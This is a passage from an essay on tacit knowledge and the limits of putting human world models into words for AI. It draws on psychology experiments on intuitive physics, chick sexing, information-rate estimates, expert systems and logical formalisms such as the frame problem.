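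To compare the tasks more directly, the researchers extended each drawn path to find where it would have crossed the height of the bucket. A student's catches barely predicted these positions, with an average correlation of 0.17, whereas four of a student's catches in a set-up predicted the fifth with an average correlation of 0.52.

The comparison has weaknesses. The students always did the drawing task last, after 480 trials on the computer, so they may have been tired or bored. They also made only four drawings, and could not score points for them as they could for catches. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the people in Caramazza's study also drew badly, and they had not done the computer tasks first.

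A second experiment tested another difference between the tasks. Students had watched the ball swing before catching or releasing it, but had drawn its path from a still picture. In the new experiment, 67 new students drew paths with a computer mouse. About half saw the pendulum swing before it stopped at the point of the cut, and the rest saw only the final position.

Watching the swing changed some drawings but did not make them more accurate. With the ball at the bottom of its swing, students who had seen it move were more likely to realise that it would keep going sideways, but no more likely to draw the correct curve. With the ball at the top, only 6 per cent of students who had seen it move drew the correct vertical drop, against 24 per cent of those who had not, apparently because those who had seen it move thought it was still moving. The students had learned something about the ball's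 speed, but they showed no sign of applying better physics to it.

### Two models or one noisy one

Smith and colleagues think people have two ways of predicting motion. One works like a simulation and gives precise quantities. The other combines simple statements, such as "the ball is moving right" and "gravity will pull it down." Placing a bucket requires precision, but people may think a drawing of the path only needs to show the general direction, so they draw it using the second method, which takes less effort. The researchers suggest testing this by requiring more precise drawings, but have not yet done so.

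They also consider a simpler explanation, in which both tasks use the same simulation but people read a whole path off it less accurately than a single landing point. A few noisy points on a curve could easily look like a straight line. They doubt this mainly because people make the same mistakes when they describe the motion in words, even if they have not drawn anything first. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on other studies with other participants. The experiment gives good evidence that people's answers depend on the task, and weaker evidence that two separate systems produce them.

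Even the model people use to position the bucket may not include the ball's path. Smith and colleagues say that people's predictions closely match the results of Newton's equations, not that people solve those equations. Someone could predict accurately where a ball will land without representing its path. If so, the students had no path to report and had to invent one when the experimenter asked.

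*Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) treats the result as a problem for the theory that people simulate physics in their heads. If people use roughly Newtonian physics to catch a ball but not to draw its path, the theory makes no general predictions until someone can say which tasks involve Newtonian physics. The criticism is fair, and it also affects anyone who wants to copy the human model into a machine, because they would need to know which model people use for each task.

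### Running a sugar factory

People have been watching things fall all their lives, so it is hard to study how their two kinds of knowledge about it develop. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, instead gave people unfamiliar systems to control. The best known is a simulated sugar factory, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, describe in detail. The player chooses how many workers to employ and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. Unknown to the player, the factory follows the rule

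P = 2W − P′

where W is the number of workers in hundreds, P is the new output in thousands of tons, and P′ is the previous output. Output cannot go below 1,000 tons or above 12,000, and on about two thirds of turns the program also moves it up or down by 1,000. If the factory has just made 5,000 tons and the player employs 800 workers, it will make about 16 − 5 = 11 thousand tons. The same 800 workers would make only about 7,000 tons if the last output had been 9,000, which few people would expect of a factory.

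Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Thinking aloud had no effect on its own, but people who received instruction and also thought aloud did control the system better. So people could not put into words what they had learned by practice, and correct information alone did not help them run the system.

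Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system well tended to do worse on questions about it. Some psychologists concluded that people have two ways of learning that interfere with each other. Buchner and colleagues explain the result differently. Once a player has reached 9,000 tons, 900 workers will keep output there, apart from the random changes. Good players therefore keep seeing the same few situations, while bad players see many more. The questions cover situations from the whole system, which gives bad players an advantage.

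In an experiment with 38 students, Buchner and colleagues found some support for this. By the second half of the game, students who had seen more kinds of situation hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). They correctly answered 56 per cent of questions about situations they had met and 39 per cent of those about situations they had not.

A second experiment fitted this explanation less well. Students whose target changed during the game saw more situations than those with a fixed target, as expected, but answered fewer questions correctly. The situations people had seen explain part of the mismatch between their control of the factory and their answers, but probably not all of it. They also don't explain why instruction improved people's answers without improving their control. An engineer who chose experts by how well they answered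 questions could end up with people who run the factory badly.

### Overrating one's own explanations

People are also poor judges of how well they can explain things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Across several versions of the study, people's ratings fell after they tried to explain. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

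The effect was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work, a possibility discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Someone who has opened hundreds of cans may feel that she understands how a can opener works when she only knows how to use one.

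People rate their own understanding more modestly after they have tried to explain something. A researcher therefore cannot pick out the good explainers by asking people in advance how much they understand, and would do better to ask afterwards. The drop in ratings is not evidence that people have a second, better model, since someone who uses a zipper every day may have no model of its teeth at all.

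### Errors in judgement and in action

Not all experiments fit the pattern these findings suggest, in which people's explanations are wrong but their actions are right. For example, people tend to overestimate the effect of weight on falling speed even when they don't have to explain or draw anything.

Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion*, let 30 students handle two balls of the same size, one of wood weighing 55 grams and one of polystyrene weighing 5. The students then watched life-size images of the balls fall about two metres down a wall, and pressed keys to make each fall faster or slower until it looked natural. Without air, both balls would accelerate at 9.81 metres per second squared. The midpoint of the range that looked natural averaged 8.98 for the wooden ball and 5.89 for the polystyrene one.

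Real air slows a light ball more than a heavy one, but not by nearly this much. Accounting for it would have justified a setting of about 9.17 for the polystyrene ball. The bias also remained when the researchers added air resistance to the simulation.

People do not seem to make this mistake when they catch things. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reports a study in which people caught falling spheres at the right moment regardless of the spheres' weight. In another study it describes, people behaved as if they knew the correct physics when they propelled real pucks of different masses towards targets in virtual reality, but used a cruder rule in a more abstract version with a monitor and key presses. Perhaps the difference is between judging and acting, rather than between putting something into words and everything else.

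But people's actions sometimes contain the same error as their predictions. The same review describes an experiment in which people carried a ball along a straight path and tried to drop it onto a target on the floor. The ball keeps moving forward as it falls, so they had to let go before they reached the target. About half of the participants let go directly above it and missed. In an earlier pencil-and-paper version, about half had also predicted that the ball would fall straight down.

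People can sometimes explain a situation better than they act in it. Davis and colleagues repeat a story by Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist and regular scuba diver, who once swam out to a boat to fetch weight belts for herself and two friends. She put on her own belt, took one of the others in each hand, got into the water and sank. She already knew that her own belt was set to leave her only just buoyant, and she could explain afterwards what had happened, but she hadn't used that knowledge when she got in.

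Davis and colleagues also give an example of everyday reasoning that simulation cannot handle. Suppose an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in another city, battered but still locked. The owner can be sure the shirt she packed is still inside. She cannot simulate the suitcase's journey, because she has no idea what happened to it. She needs only the rule that things stay in closed containers, which she can easily state. Researchers have tried to write down large numbers of such rules for machines.

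An interviewer may also be able to get answers from the better model by asking people to imagine doing something and report what happens, instead of asking for the principle behind it. Davis and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Schwartz that used two glasses of equal height, one narrow and one wide, filled to the same level. The narrow glass has to be tilted further before the water pours out, but 19 out of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses got this wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

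### Asking the wrong question

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) argues that many experiments that seem to reveal unconscious knowledge asked people about the wrong thing. In a typical experiment, participants memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules, and then judge whether new strings follow them too. They do better than chance but cannot state the rules. They may be relying on something other than the rules, such as remembering that many of the strings began with the same two letters. Experimenters who ask only about the rules would miss this knowledge and could wrongly conclude that participants had learned the rules unconsciously.

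On this view, people who cannot state a rule may still be aware of what they know, which consists of examples and fragments. A test of awareness has to measure the kind of knowledge people used and be sensitive enough to detect all of it. Shanks and St. John reviewed several areas of research and found no satisfactory evidence of unconscious learning in any of them.

They thought one study had come close. Hayes and Broadbent had people try to make a simulated person friendly by choosing how to behave towards it. In one version, its reaction depended on the player's latest choice, and players could describe the rule accurately. In the other, it depended on the choice before that, and players described the rule poorly. The researchers then changed the rule, which disrupted players of the second version more. When everyone also had to produce random letters or digits, the change disrupted players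 of the first version more. This reversal suggested that players used a different learning system for each version. But Green and Shanks repeated the experiment and found that the change affected both versions about equally.

The dispute has been hard to settle. Reber (2013) points out that researchers define this kind of learning by the absence of awareness, or of dependence on a particular brain system, and nobody can prove an absence. When people can't report what they learned, a better question might still have shown that they knew it.

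The criticism applies well to the sugar factory, where players may have remembered particular situations and the questionnaire often asked about others. It applies less to the pendulum experiment, whose result does not depend on whether any knowledge is unconscious. The same students gave one answer with a bucket and another with a pencil, and both answers implied a landing point. If Shanks and St. John are right, dataset builders could capture more of what people know by asking for remembered examples instead of rules.

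### What a dataset of explanations would contain

Premise 3 of the argument is that people cannot state what they cannot observe. In these experiments, many people instead described a different model from the one their actions followed. For people building an AI system, this may be worse than getting no answer, because a wrong answer is harder to notice in the data than a missing one.

Suppose a company wanted to teach a machine how people expect objects to move, and paid Smith and colleagues' students to draw paths. Each drawing could honestly record what the student thought when asked. A network trained on the drawings would learn that balls often fly off pendulums in straight lines. More drawings would improve its predictions of new drawings, but would not bring it closer to the model most of the students used to place the bucket.

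The usual data checks would catch only some of this. Averaging many drawings would cancel some of the students' errors, because those errors varied a lot from person to person. But averaging cannot remove an error that most people share, and comparing people's answers would make such an error look like reliable knowledge. Asking people how well they understood the problem would not help much, because they overrate their explanations so much.

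The company would do better to record the catches and releases too, and look for where they disagree with the drawings. With a pendulum, it could also compare both with the equations, but there are no such equations for most of what the woman with the coffee predicts as she crosses the room. If she says that she watches people's elbows, but actually slows down when a man's shoulders turn, her explanation will seem correct until someone compares it with a recording of how she moved.

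## Tacit knowledge: what cannot be said and what has not yet been said

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that people can have a skill without being able to explain it. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. He later opened *The Tacit Dimension* with the same thought: "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Tacit knowledge*, a 2020 philosophy blog post).

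Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder has not put, or cannot put, into words. Premise 3, that people cannot state what they cannot observe, depends on the knowledge being impossible to put into words, because a patient interviewer could still draw out what people have merely not said yet.

Polanyi based his claim on how attention works. Someone who feels her way through a dark room with a stick at first notices it jerking against her palm. With practice she stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching the wall. She still depends on the jerks, which are her only evidence of the wall, but her attention is now on the wall. Polanyi called her awareness of the wall focal and her awareness of the jerks subsidiary. He thought that in every skill and every act of recognition, a person relies on many details to attend to the whole they make up.

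He also thought that nobody can use a detail and focus on it at the same time. If a speaker repeats "table" twenty times while concentrating on her lips and tongue, the word loses its meaning, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play. People can report what they are attending to, as Ericsson and Simon later argued, but while using a skill, they are attending to something other than the details that make it work.

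Faces were one of Polanyi's favourite examples of tacit knowledge. The British police of his day built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and he pointed out that even the finished picture was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about.

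This argument limits what people can say while they are using a skill, but it does not show that nobody can ever describe the details. Polanyi accepted that studies of people's movements can identify some of them; his point was that the cyclist could already ride before anyone did such a study. He added that these studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment of a skill still has to discover how to combine them. He also denied that teaching a skill amounts to telling someone how to do it. A teacher can give instructions and point to examples, but the pupil has to work out for herself what the examples have in common. A neural network also has to learn for itself what its training examples have in common.

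### Why a rule is never enough by itself

Polanyi went further in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), where he argued that no knowledge can be wholly explicit, because people have to understand a statement before they can use it. Someone who had never seen a car could memorize a driving manual but would still have to find the parts it mentions and learn what its instructions mean by practicing at the wheel.

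Single words depend on the listener in the same way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" works only if the listener already has an entry to look up, and that entry may differ from the speaker's. In a study the paper describes, common nouns such as "penguin" had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, and each person assumed that others shared theirs.

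The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a related argument in 1945 against the view that all knowledge is knowledge of facts. Suppose a person had to consult a rule before she could act intelligently. She might do this badly, by picking the wrong rule or misjudging whether it fits. To do it intelligently, she would first have to consult a rule about choosing rules, then another about that, without end. People do act intelligently, so at some point they must apply a rule without consulting another. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true.

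Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle in a 2001 article, *Knowing How*, that a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for her to ride. They answer Ryle's regress argument by denying that people have to consult a fact before they act on it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because she knows that this opens the door, without having to think about it first. An obvious objection is that a person can watch a cyclist, think "that is a way for me to ride", and still fall off when she tries. Stanley and Williamson reply that knowing how to ride requires knowing the fact under a practical "mode of presentation", which means thinking of the way of riding as something to do and not just something to watch. Critics suspect that this reintroduces Ryle's know-how under another name.

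Premise 3 does not depend much on who is right. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the cyclist knows a fact, but she may be able to express it only by getting on the bicycle and saying "like this". On Ryle's view she knows no such fact, but an engineer who studies her riding may still be able to write down what she does.

The regress does matter for machines, because it shows that a set of statements does nothing until something applies them. In a computer, the circuits apply them. A processor adds two numbers because of how engineers built it, without looking up a rule for adding, so the regress stops at the circuits. But the circuits can apply a rule only if programmers have reduced every term in it, even "elbow", to operations the machine can carry out.

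### A rule that does not help the rider

Polanyi's own example of a useless rule was about cycling. If a bicycle is tipping to one side, the rider can stay up by steering towards that side. In a steady curve of radius r at speed v, the bicycle balances when it leans at an angle a such that

r = v² / (g tan a)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles, tan a is nearly equal to a, which gives Polanyi's version: the radius should be proportional to v²/a. A cyclist leaning at 5 degrees while travelling at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed she needs one of about 7 metres.

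The rule is also incomplete. *Physics of bicycle riding*, from the Swiss Physical Society, explains that at very low speeds the centrifugal force is too weak to hold the bicycle up, so the rider depends on a different force produced by turning the handlebars quickly.

Nobody learns to ride by memorising this equation, and Polanyi called such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". People think too slowly to measure their lean, calculate a radius and steer along it before they fall. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has argued that if a bicycle fell over slowly enough, as it might in very weak gravity, a person could balance it by following written instructions. A machine with a tilt sensor and a motor on the handlebars can do the calculations fast enough in Earth's gravity.

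Such a machine would not necessarily ride as people do, because the equation describes what keeps a bicycle up, not how riders keep it up. Finding that out requires measuring riders. An ordinary bicycle partly steadies itself, which makes it hard to tell how much of the steering comes from the rider, so one experiment used a bicycle without the usual self-steadying features. The riders also wore blindfolds to limit the information they could use. Recordings showed that they continually turned the handlebars to match how fast the bicycle was tipping, with a short delay, and added brief pushes to control their direction. An engineer could program a rule like that, though the riders presumably could not state the rule they were using.

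### A skill that experts had not described

Chick sexing is a harder test because the experts had no physics to rely on. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feeding them, but obvious signs such as a rooster's comb take about a month to appear. A sexer opens the vent of a day-old chick with her thumbs and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. Yet according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

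The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at photographs of these bumps on and off for almost twenty years without seeing any difference between the sexes. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Margaret Shiffrar found one. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". The researchers sketched the difference and showed it to Carlson, who agreed with it.

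They then tested whether they could teach it. People with no experience judged the sex of the chicks in the 18 photographs. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shapes to look for, and judged the same photographs again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. Another group took the test twice without the sheet, and scored 59 per cent and then 54 per cent. Five professional sexers scored 72 per cent.

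This result does not show that a minute's reading teaches more about sexing chicks than 20 years in a hatchery. The photographs came from articles on rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84 per cent and the instructed novices' to 90. The professionals were also used to live chicks, whose bumps they could squeeze to see how the shape changed, and had never seen photographs of them. The novices had not learned to handle a chick. The researchers also tested the rule on the same 18 photographs that had helped them find it, so the scores may overstate how well it would work on new ones.

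The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the rule captures something the experts use. Before instruction, novices and professionals mostly found different photographs hard (a correlation of 0.21). After instruction, the correlation was 0.82. Some of this agreement may come from misleading photographs. For example, all five professionals got one photograph of a female wrong because the camera angle made a concave bump look convex.

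The rule does not cover everything the professionals know. They reported needing an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, but 3.3 years to reach their best, about 99.4 per cent. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of the rare types would speed up this learning. If so, people could also record the rest of the skill, but as a long list of cases rather than a rule.

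Premise 3 therefore fails for part of this skill. Carlson could point to the right place and two psychologists could describe what was there, but neither he nor they had done both alone. They were lucky that the answer was a simple shape. Biederman and Shiffrar accept that other tasks may have no such contrast to find. Later studies have measured how much of people's judgement remains unaccounted for after researchers have stated all the criteria they can.

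### Three reasons why knowledge stays unsaid

Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from saying it. "Relational" tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but do not, perhaps because it is secret, because nobody has asked, or because they wrongly assume that the listener already has it. The shape of the bump seems to be relational knowledge, since a diagram would have been enough to convey it, but no trainer had drawn one. Collins studied a case in which Western laboratories could not reproduce a Moscow laboratory's measurements of a property of sapphire crystals. Western scientists came to doubt the results until both sides did the measurements together. A machine could acquire this sort of knowledge if people told it, but one that had read only the published papers would have lacked it, as the Western laboratories did.

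"Somatic" tacit knowledge, such as the cyclist's ability to balance, is in people's bodies and brains. Collins thinks that scientists could in principle describe it, and the recordings of blindfolded riders suggest that he is right. A machine could acquire it from such a description or from its own practice. An exact copy of the human skill may not suit a machine, though, because a robot with a different weight and faster motors will need to steer differently.

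"Collective" tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding it in traffic, which also requires knowing how local drivers and cyclists expect each other to behave. These conventions differ from place to place and change over time, as the rules of a language do. Collins thinks nobody knows how to make such knowledge explicit, and that people acquire it by taking part in the community.

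Language models have acquired a good deal of this kind of knowledge, which had looked like the hardest to give a machine. They write idiomatic English although nobody has written out its full rules, and they learned to do so mainly from text. Collins may still be right that people cannot state these rules, but the models show that a machine does not always need them stated. That is a problem for premise 4, not premise 3. His point about taking part still has some force, because a model that stopped training last year will miss this year's changes in the language. Models are also starting to cause some of those changes. Xie and Alanwar report that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release.

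### How long it would take to say everything

Perhaps people could put most of what they know into words if asked the right questions, but there is too much of it. An adult's knowledge of her native language is one large, mostly tacit body of knowledge whose size we can roughly estimate.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, measure what a learner knows by how much uncertainty she has got rid of:

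information learned = uncertainty before learning − uncertainty after learning

"Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition" estimates how many bits of information an English speaker learns about the language. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The paper assumes that a speaker knows 40,000 words and idioms. It treats each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions, and estimates that learning a word provides about one bit per dimension, so meanings take 40,000 × 300 = 12 million bits. The sounds that make up the words add about 400,000 bits, how often each word is used adds about 80,000, and grammar adds only about 700. The total is about 12.5 million bits, slightly more than a floppy disk holds.

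The other half of the calculation is how fast people can get information out. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate about 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general. An advanced typist types two words a second, each about five characters long. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. They get similar figures for very different tasks, such as memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube, where a champion who needs 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits per second.

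At 10 bits per second, 12.5 million bits take 1.25 million seconds. A speaker could therefore dictate her knowledge of English in about two weeks of nonstop speech, or about nine weeks of ordinary working days.

Both numbers are rough, but correcting them would not stretch the dictation from weeks to centuries. Mollica and Piantadosi give a range of 0.8 to 40.8 million bits, or 22 hours to 47 days of dictation. Their formula for meanings also appears to give half the correct value, because it uses the standard deviation of a bell curve where the usual entropy formula uses the standard deviation squared. Correcting this would double the best guess to about four weeks, which is still within their range. Zheng and Meister's table of results also includes an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, and at that speed the dictation would take less than four days.

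More importantly, the estimate of 10 bits per second covers only differences that affect the outcome of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Xie and Alanwar report an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought and that the unconscious control of movement carries far more information. The objection does not make dictation any faster, since dictation is deliberate, but it suggests that there may be much more to dictate.

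The 12.5-million-bit figure also leaves out much of language, including tone of voice, how people structure a conversation, what they imply, and which words tend to follow which. Language is also only part of a world model. The figure includes knowing what the word "coffee" means, but not knowing how coffee moves in a cup.

Nobody has a good estimate for a whole world model, but Zheng and Meister suggest some upper limits. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting, would end up with about 30 billion bits. They think unconscious learning would add little. For example, they calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes need only about two bits to adapt to the narrower range of angles. That example is weak evidence about motor skills, so the limit may be too low. Counting the connections between brain cells and assuming that each can store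 about 5 bits gives a much higher limit.

| What the speaker has to convey | Bits | Time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a language, best guess (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 2 weeks |
| Knowledge of a language, upper estimate (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 40.8 million | 7 weeks |
| Everything learned in 100 years at 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 30 billion | about 100 years |
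| The strength of every connection in the brain (Zheng and Meister) | 500 trillion | 1.6 million years |

The last row would be hopeless to dictate, but Zheng and Meister regard it as a vast overestimate of what a brain needs to store. The third row is feasible, since a thousand people could divide up the century of dictation and finish in about five weeks.

However, even the two-week figure assumes that the speaker can dictate the meaning of "accordion" in so few bits by looking up the word's position on 300 dimensions in her own head and reading out the answers. She can't do this, and Mollica and Piantadosi point out that there is no accepted theory of what those dimensions would be. She would have to explain the word in ordinary sentences instead, which work only for a listener who already knows most of the other words.

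How much she has to say therefore depends on what the listener already knows. For their lowest estimate, Mollica and Piantadosi assume that a learner is born with all 40,000 meanings and only has to learn which word goes with each. Learning this takes about 554,000 bits, or 15 hours of dictation.

A person's knowledge of language, then, is small enough to dictate. At five bits a word, 12.5 million bits is the information in about 2.5 million words of English, whereas Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person has taken in 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20. Size may be a problem for the rest of the world model, especially where the knowledge consists of rare cases, as with the chick sexers. But access is the more basic problem, because extra speakers can shorten the dictation only if they can find out what to say.

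## Writing common sense down as rules and axioms

When people manage to put part of their knowledge into words, another adult can usually use it, because she fills the gaps from her own model of the world. A program can fill them only with what somebody has also written down. From the late 1950s, AI researchers tried to write down enough for programs to reason about medicine, kitchens and much else. They kept finding that an explanation any adult would accept left out much of what a program needed.

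### Interviewing experts

An expert system is a program that solves problems by applying a large body of knowledge about one field. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One rule was roughly that if a bacterium holds a certain dye, is round and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus.

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called the people who build such systems "knowledge engineers". They would interview a specialist, turn the answers into rules, run the program on some cases, and ask the specialist where it had gone wrong. The difficulties of this work became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Learning linear causal models* points out that for many jobs people would like to give to robots, there is no human expert to interview.

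Even so, expert systems were fashionable, and the main AI conference of 1985 drew more than 7,500 people. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) compared the expectations of the time with what had happened in actual projects, and advised builders to choose their applications more carefully.

Later researchers used cognitive task analysis to measure how much experts leave out. In this structured interview, an expert goes through a task step by step and answers questions about each decision. Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway, and then interviewed them. While teaching, the surgeons left out about half of the physical actions and about 70 per cent of the decisions on the full list of steps. Even when interviewed, a surgeon supplied only about two thirds of the list on average. The sample is very small,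 but the result fits Ericsson and Simon's argument that practice makes steps harder to report.

Better interviews can recover some of these steps, but they are less likely to recover knowledge that neither the expert nor the interviewer thinks of as expertise. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the example of a patient with cholera. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic, which would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before the two weeks were up. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, without being told. MYCIN had no rule about this because its rules did not represent what happens to a patient over time.

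### Cracking an egg in logic

To find out what a program would need for everyday reasoning, researchers set each other problems from daily life. In 1997, Ernest Davis contributed one of the best known, which Miller and Morgenstern give in full in *Problem Page*. A cook hits a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl, and pulls the two halves of the shell apart. The contents fall into the bowl with the yolk unbroken, and the cook still holds the shell. The task is to write down general facts from which this outcome follows.

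A first attempt might use three axioms, which are statements that a program takes as true and reasons from. Here e is an egg, b is a bowl, ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The axioms leave out time for brevity.

1. RawEgg(e) ∧ Hits(e, b) → Cracked(e)
2. Cracked(e) ∧ PulledApart(e) → Open(e)
3. Open(e) ∧ Over(e, b) → ContentsIn(e, b)

Given that the cook hits a raw egg on the bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls it apart, a program can apply the three axioms in turn and derive that the contents are in the bowl. Most cooks would accept the axioms as a fair account of what happens. But the axioms handle the variants listed with the problem badly.

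| Change | What a person would expect | What follows from the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| The bowl is made of soft clay | The rim dents and the egg stays whole | By axiom 1, the egg cracks |
| The cook brings the egg to the rim very slowly | Nothing happens to the egg | By axiom 1, the egg cracks |
| The cook swings the egg very fast | The egg smashes and much of it misses the bowl | By axiom 3, the contents end up in the bowl |
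| The bowl is upside down | The contents run off it | By axiom 3, the contents end up in the bowl |
| The egg is hard-boiled | The shell cracks but nothing pours out | Nothing, because axiom 1 covers only raw eggs |

A programmer could repair axiom 1 by adding the hardness of the bowl and the force f of the blow:

RawEgg(e) ∧ Hits(e, b, f) ∧ Hard(b) ∧ f > m ∧ f < n → Cracked(e)

Now she needs a value for m, the smallest force that cracks an egg, and for n, the force that smashes it. Cooks hit eggs with a force between m and n every day, but few could say what either number is. She also needs axioms that let the program work out that glass is hard, wet clay is soft, and clay from a kiln is hard again. If someone mentions "a bowl" without naming the material, a person assumes that it is hard enough, but after the repair the program can no longer derive that the egg will crack.

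A formalization should not need a separate patch for each variant of a problem. McCarthy used the term "elaboration tolerance" for how well a formal description handles changes to the problem. Miller and Morgenstern expect a solution to handle a wide range of variants and to contain parts that researchers can reuse. They add that anyone who has no difficulty producing a solution should be suspicious of it.

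The published solutions to the egg-cracking problem are long, although a child can learn to crack an egg from a short demonstration. *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (Morgenstern, 2001) takes 52 pages. *An attempt to formalise a non-trivial benchmark problem in common sense reasoning* (Shanahan, 2004) takes 25, some of which discuss questions of method, such as how a robot could connect the symbols with its own experience. A second kitchen task should take less work, because axioms about containers or falling liquid could be reused.

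Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, used simulation instead of logic. Their program represents an eggshell as 60 particles joined by 90 springy links that can snap, and applies simple rules for gravity, momentum and rigidity. When they dropped the simulated egg onto a table, the shell cracked along its sides, although they had written no axiom about how cracks spread. The egg is also easier to change than with axioms. To make a chocolate one, a programmer gives the shell the texture of chocolate and deletes the yolk and white.

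This looks like a better way to write down intuitive physics, and it is close to the "mental physics engine" that some psychologists think people use. But a programmer still has to choose how stiff and brittle each link is. Johnston and Williams mostly demonstrated their system and did not test it systematically on the variants, partly because no standard measure of elaboration tolerance existed. A simulation also needs a definite starting scene, so it would not help the owner of the lost suitcase, who knows her shirt is still inside but not where the suitcase has been.

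### The frame problem

Even a complete list of what an action changes is not enough, because a program also needs to know what the action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: an object has the new colour after someone paints it, and the new position after someone moves it. Suppose a person paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can derive that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour when an object is moved.

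The obvious remedy is to add a statement, called a frame axiom, for every action and every property that the action does not affect. A small world with 50 actions and 100 properties has 5,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, 100 of these pairs are effects, and the other 4,900 need frame axioms. The programmer would have to state that opening a door does not change the colour of the egg, that answering the phone does not change it, and so on.

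Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, found a much shorter way to write this down, which Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explain. The programmer takes one property at a time and lists everything that can change it. For being broken, the list might look like this:

An object x is broken after an action if and only if

- the action was dropping x, and x is fragile; or
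- the action was setting off a bomb next to x; or
- x was already broken, and the action was not repairing x.

This is a successor-state axiom. Suppose someone talks on the phone near an unbroken cup. Talking on the phone is not dropping the cup or setting off a bomb, and the cup was not already broken, so the program can derive that it is still whole without a specific statement about phones and cups. The small world now needs 100 successor-state axioms, one for each property, in place of the 4,900 frame axioms. It also needs 50 axioms giving the conditions under which each action is possible, and statements that actions with different names are different actions.

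The saving comes from the words "only if", with which the programmer asserts that she has listed every way a thing can break. If she forgot about sitting on things, the program will derive that a pair of glasses survived being sat on. Without "only if", it would derive nothing about whether the glasses broke, which is less useful but also less dangerous.

The basic version also assumes that only one agent acts, that actions happen one at a time, and that nothing changes continuously, so it can't describe a bath gradually filling with water. Extensions can deal with many of these limits. A description of the woman carrying coffee through a party would need all of these extensions at once, because several people are moving around her while the coffee swings in the cup.

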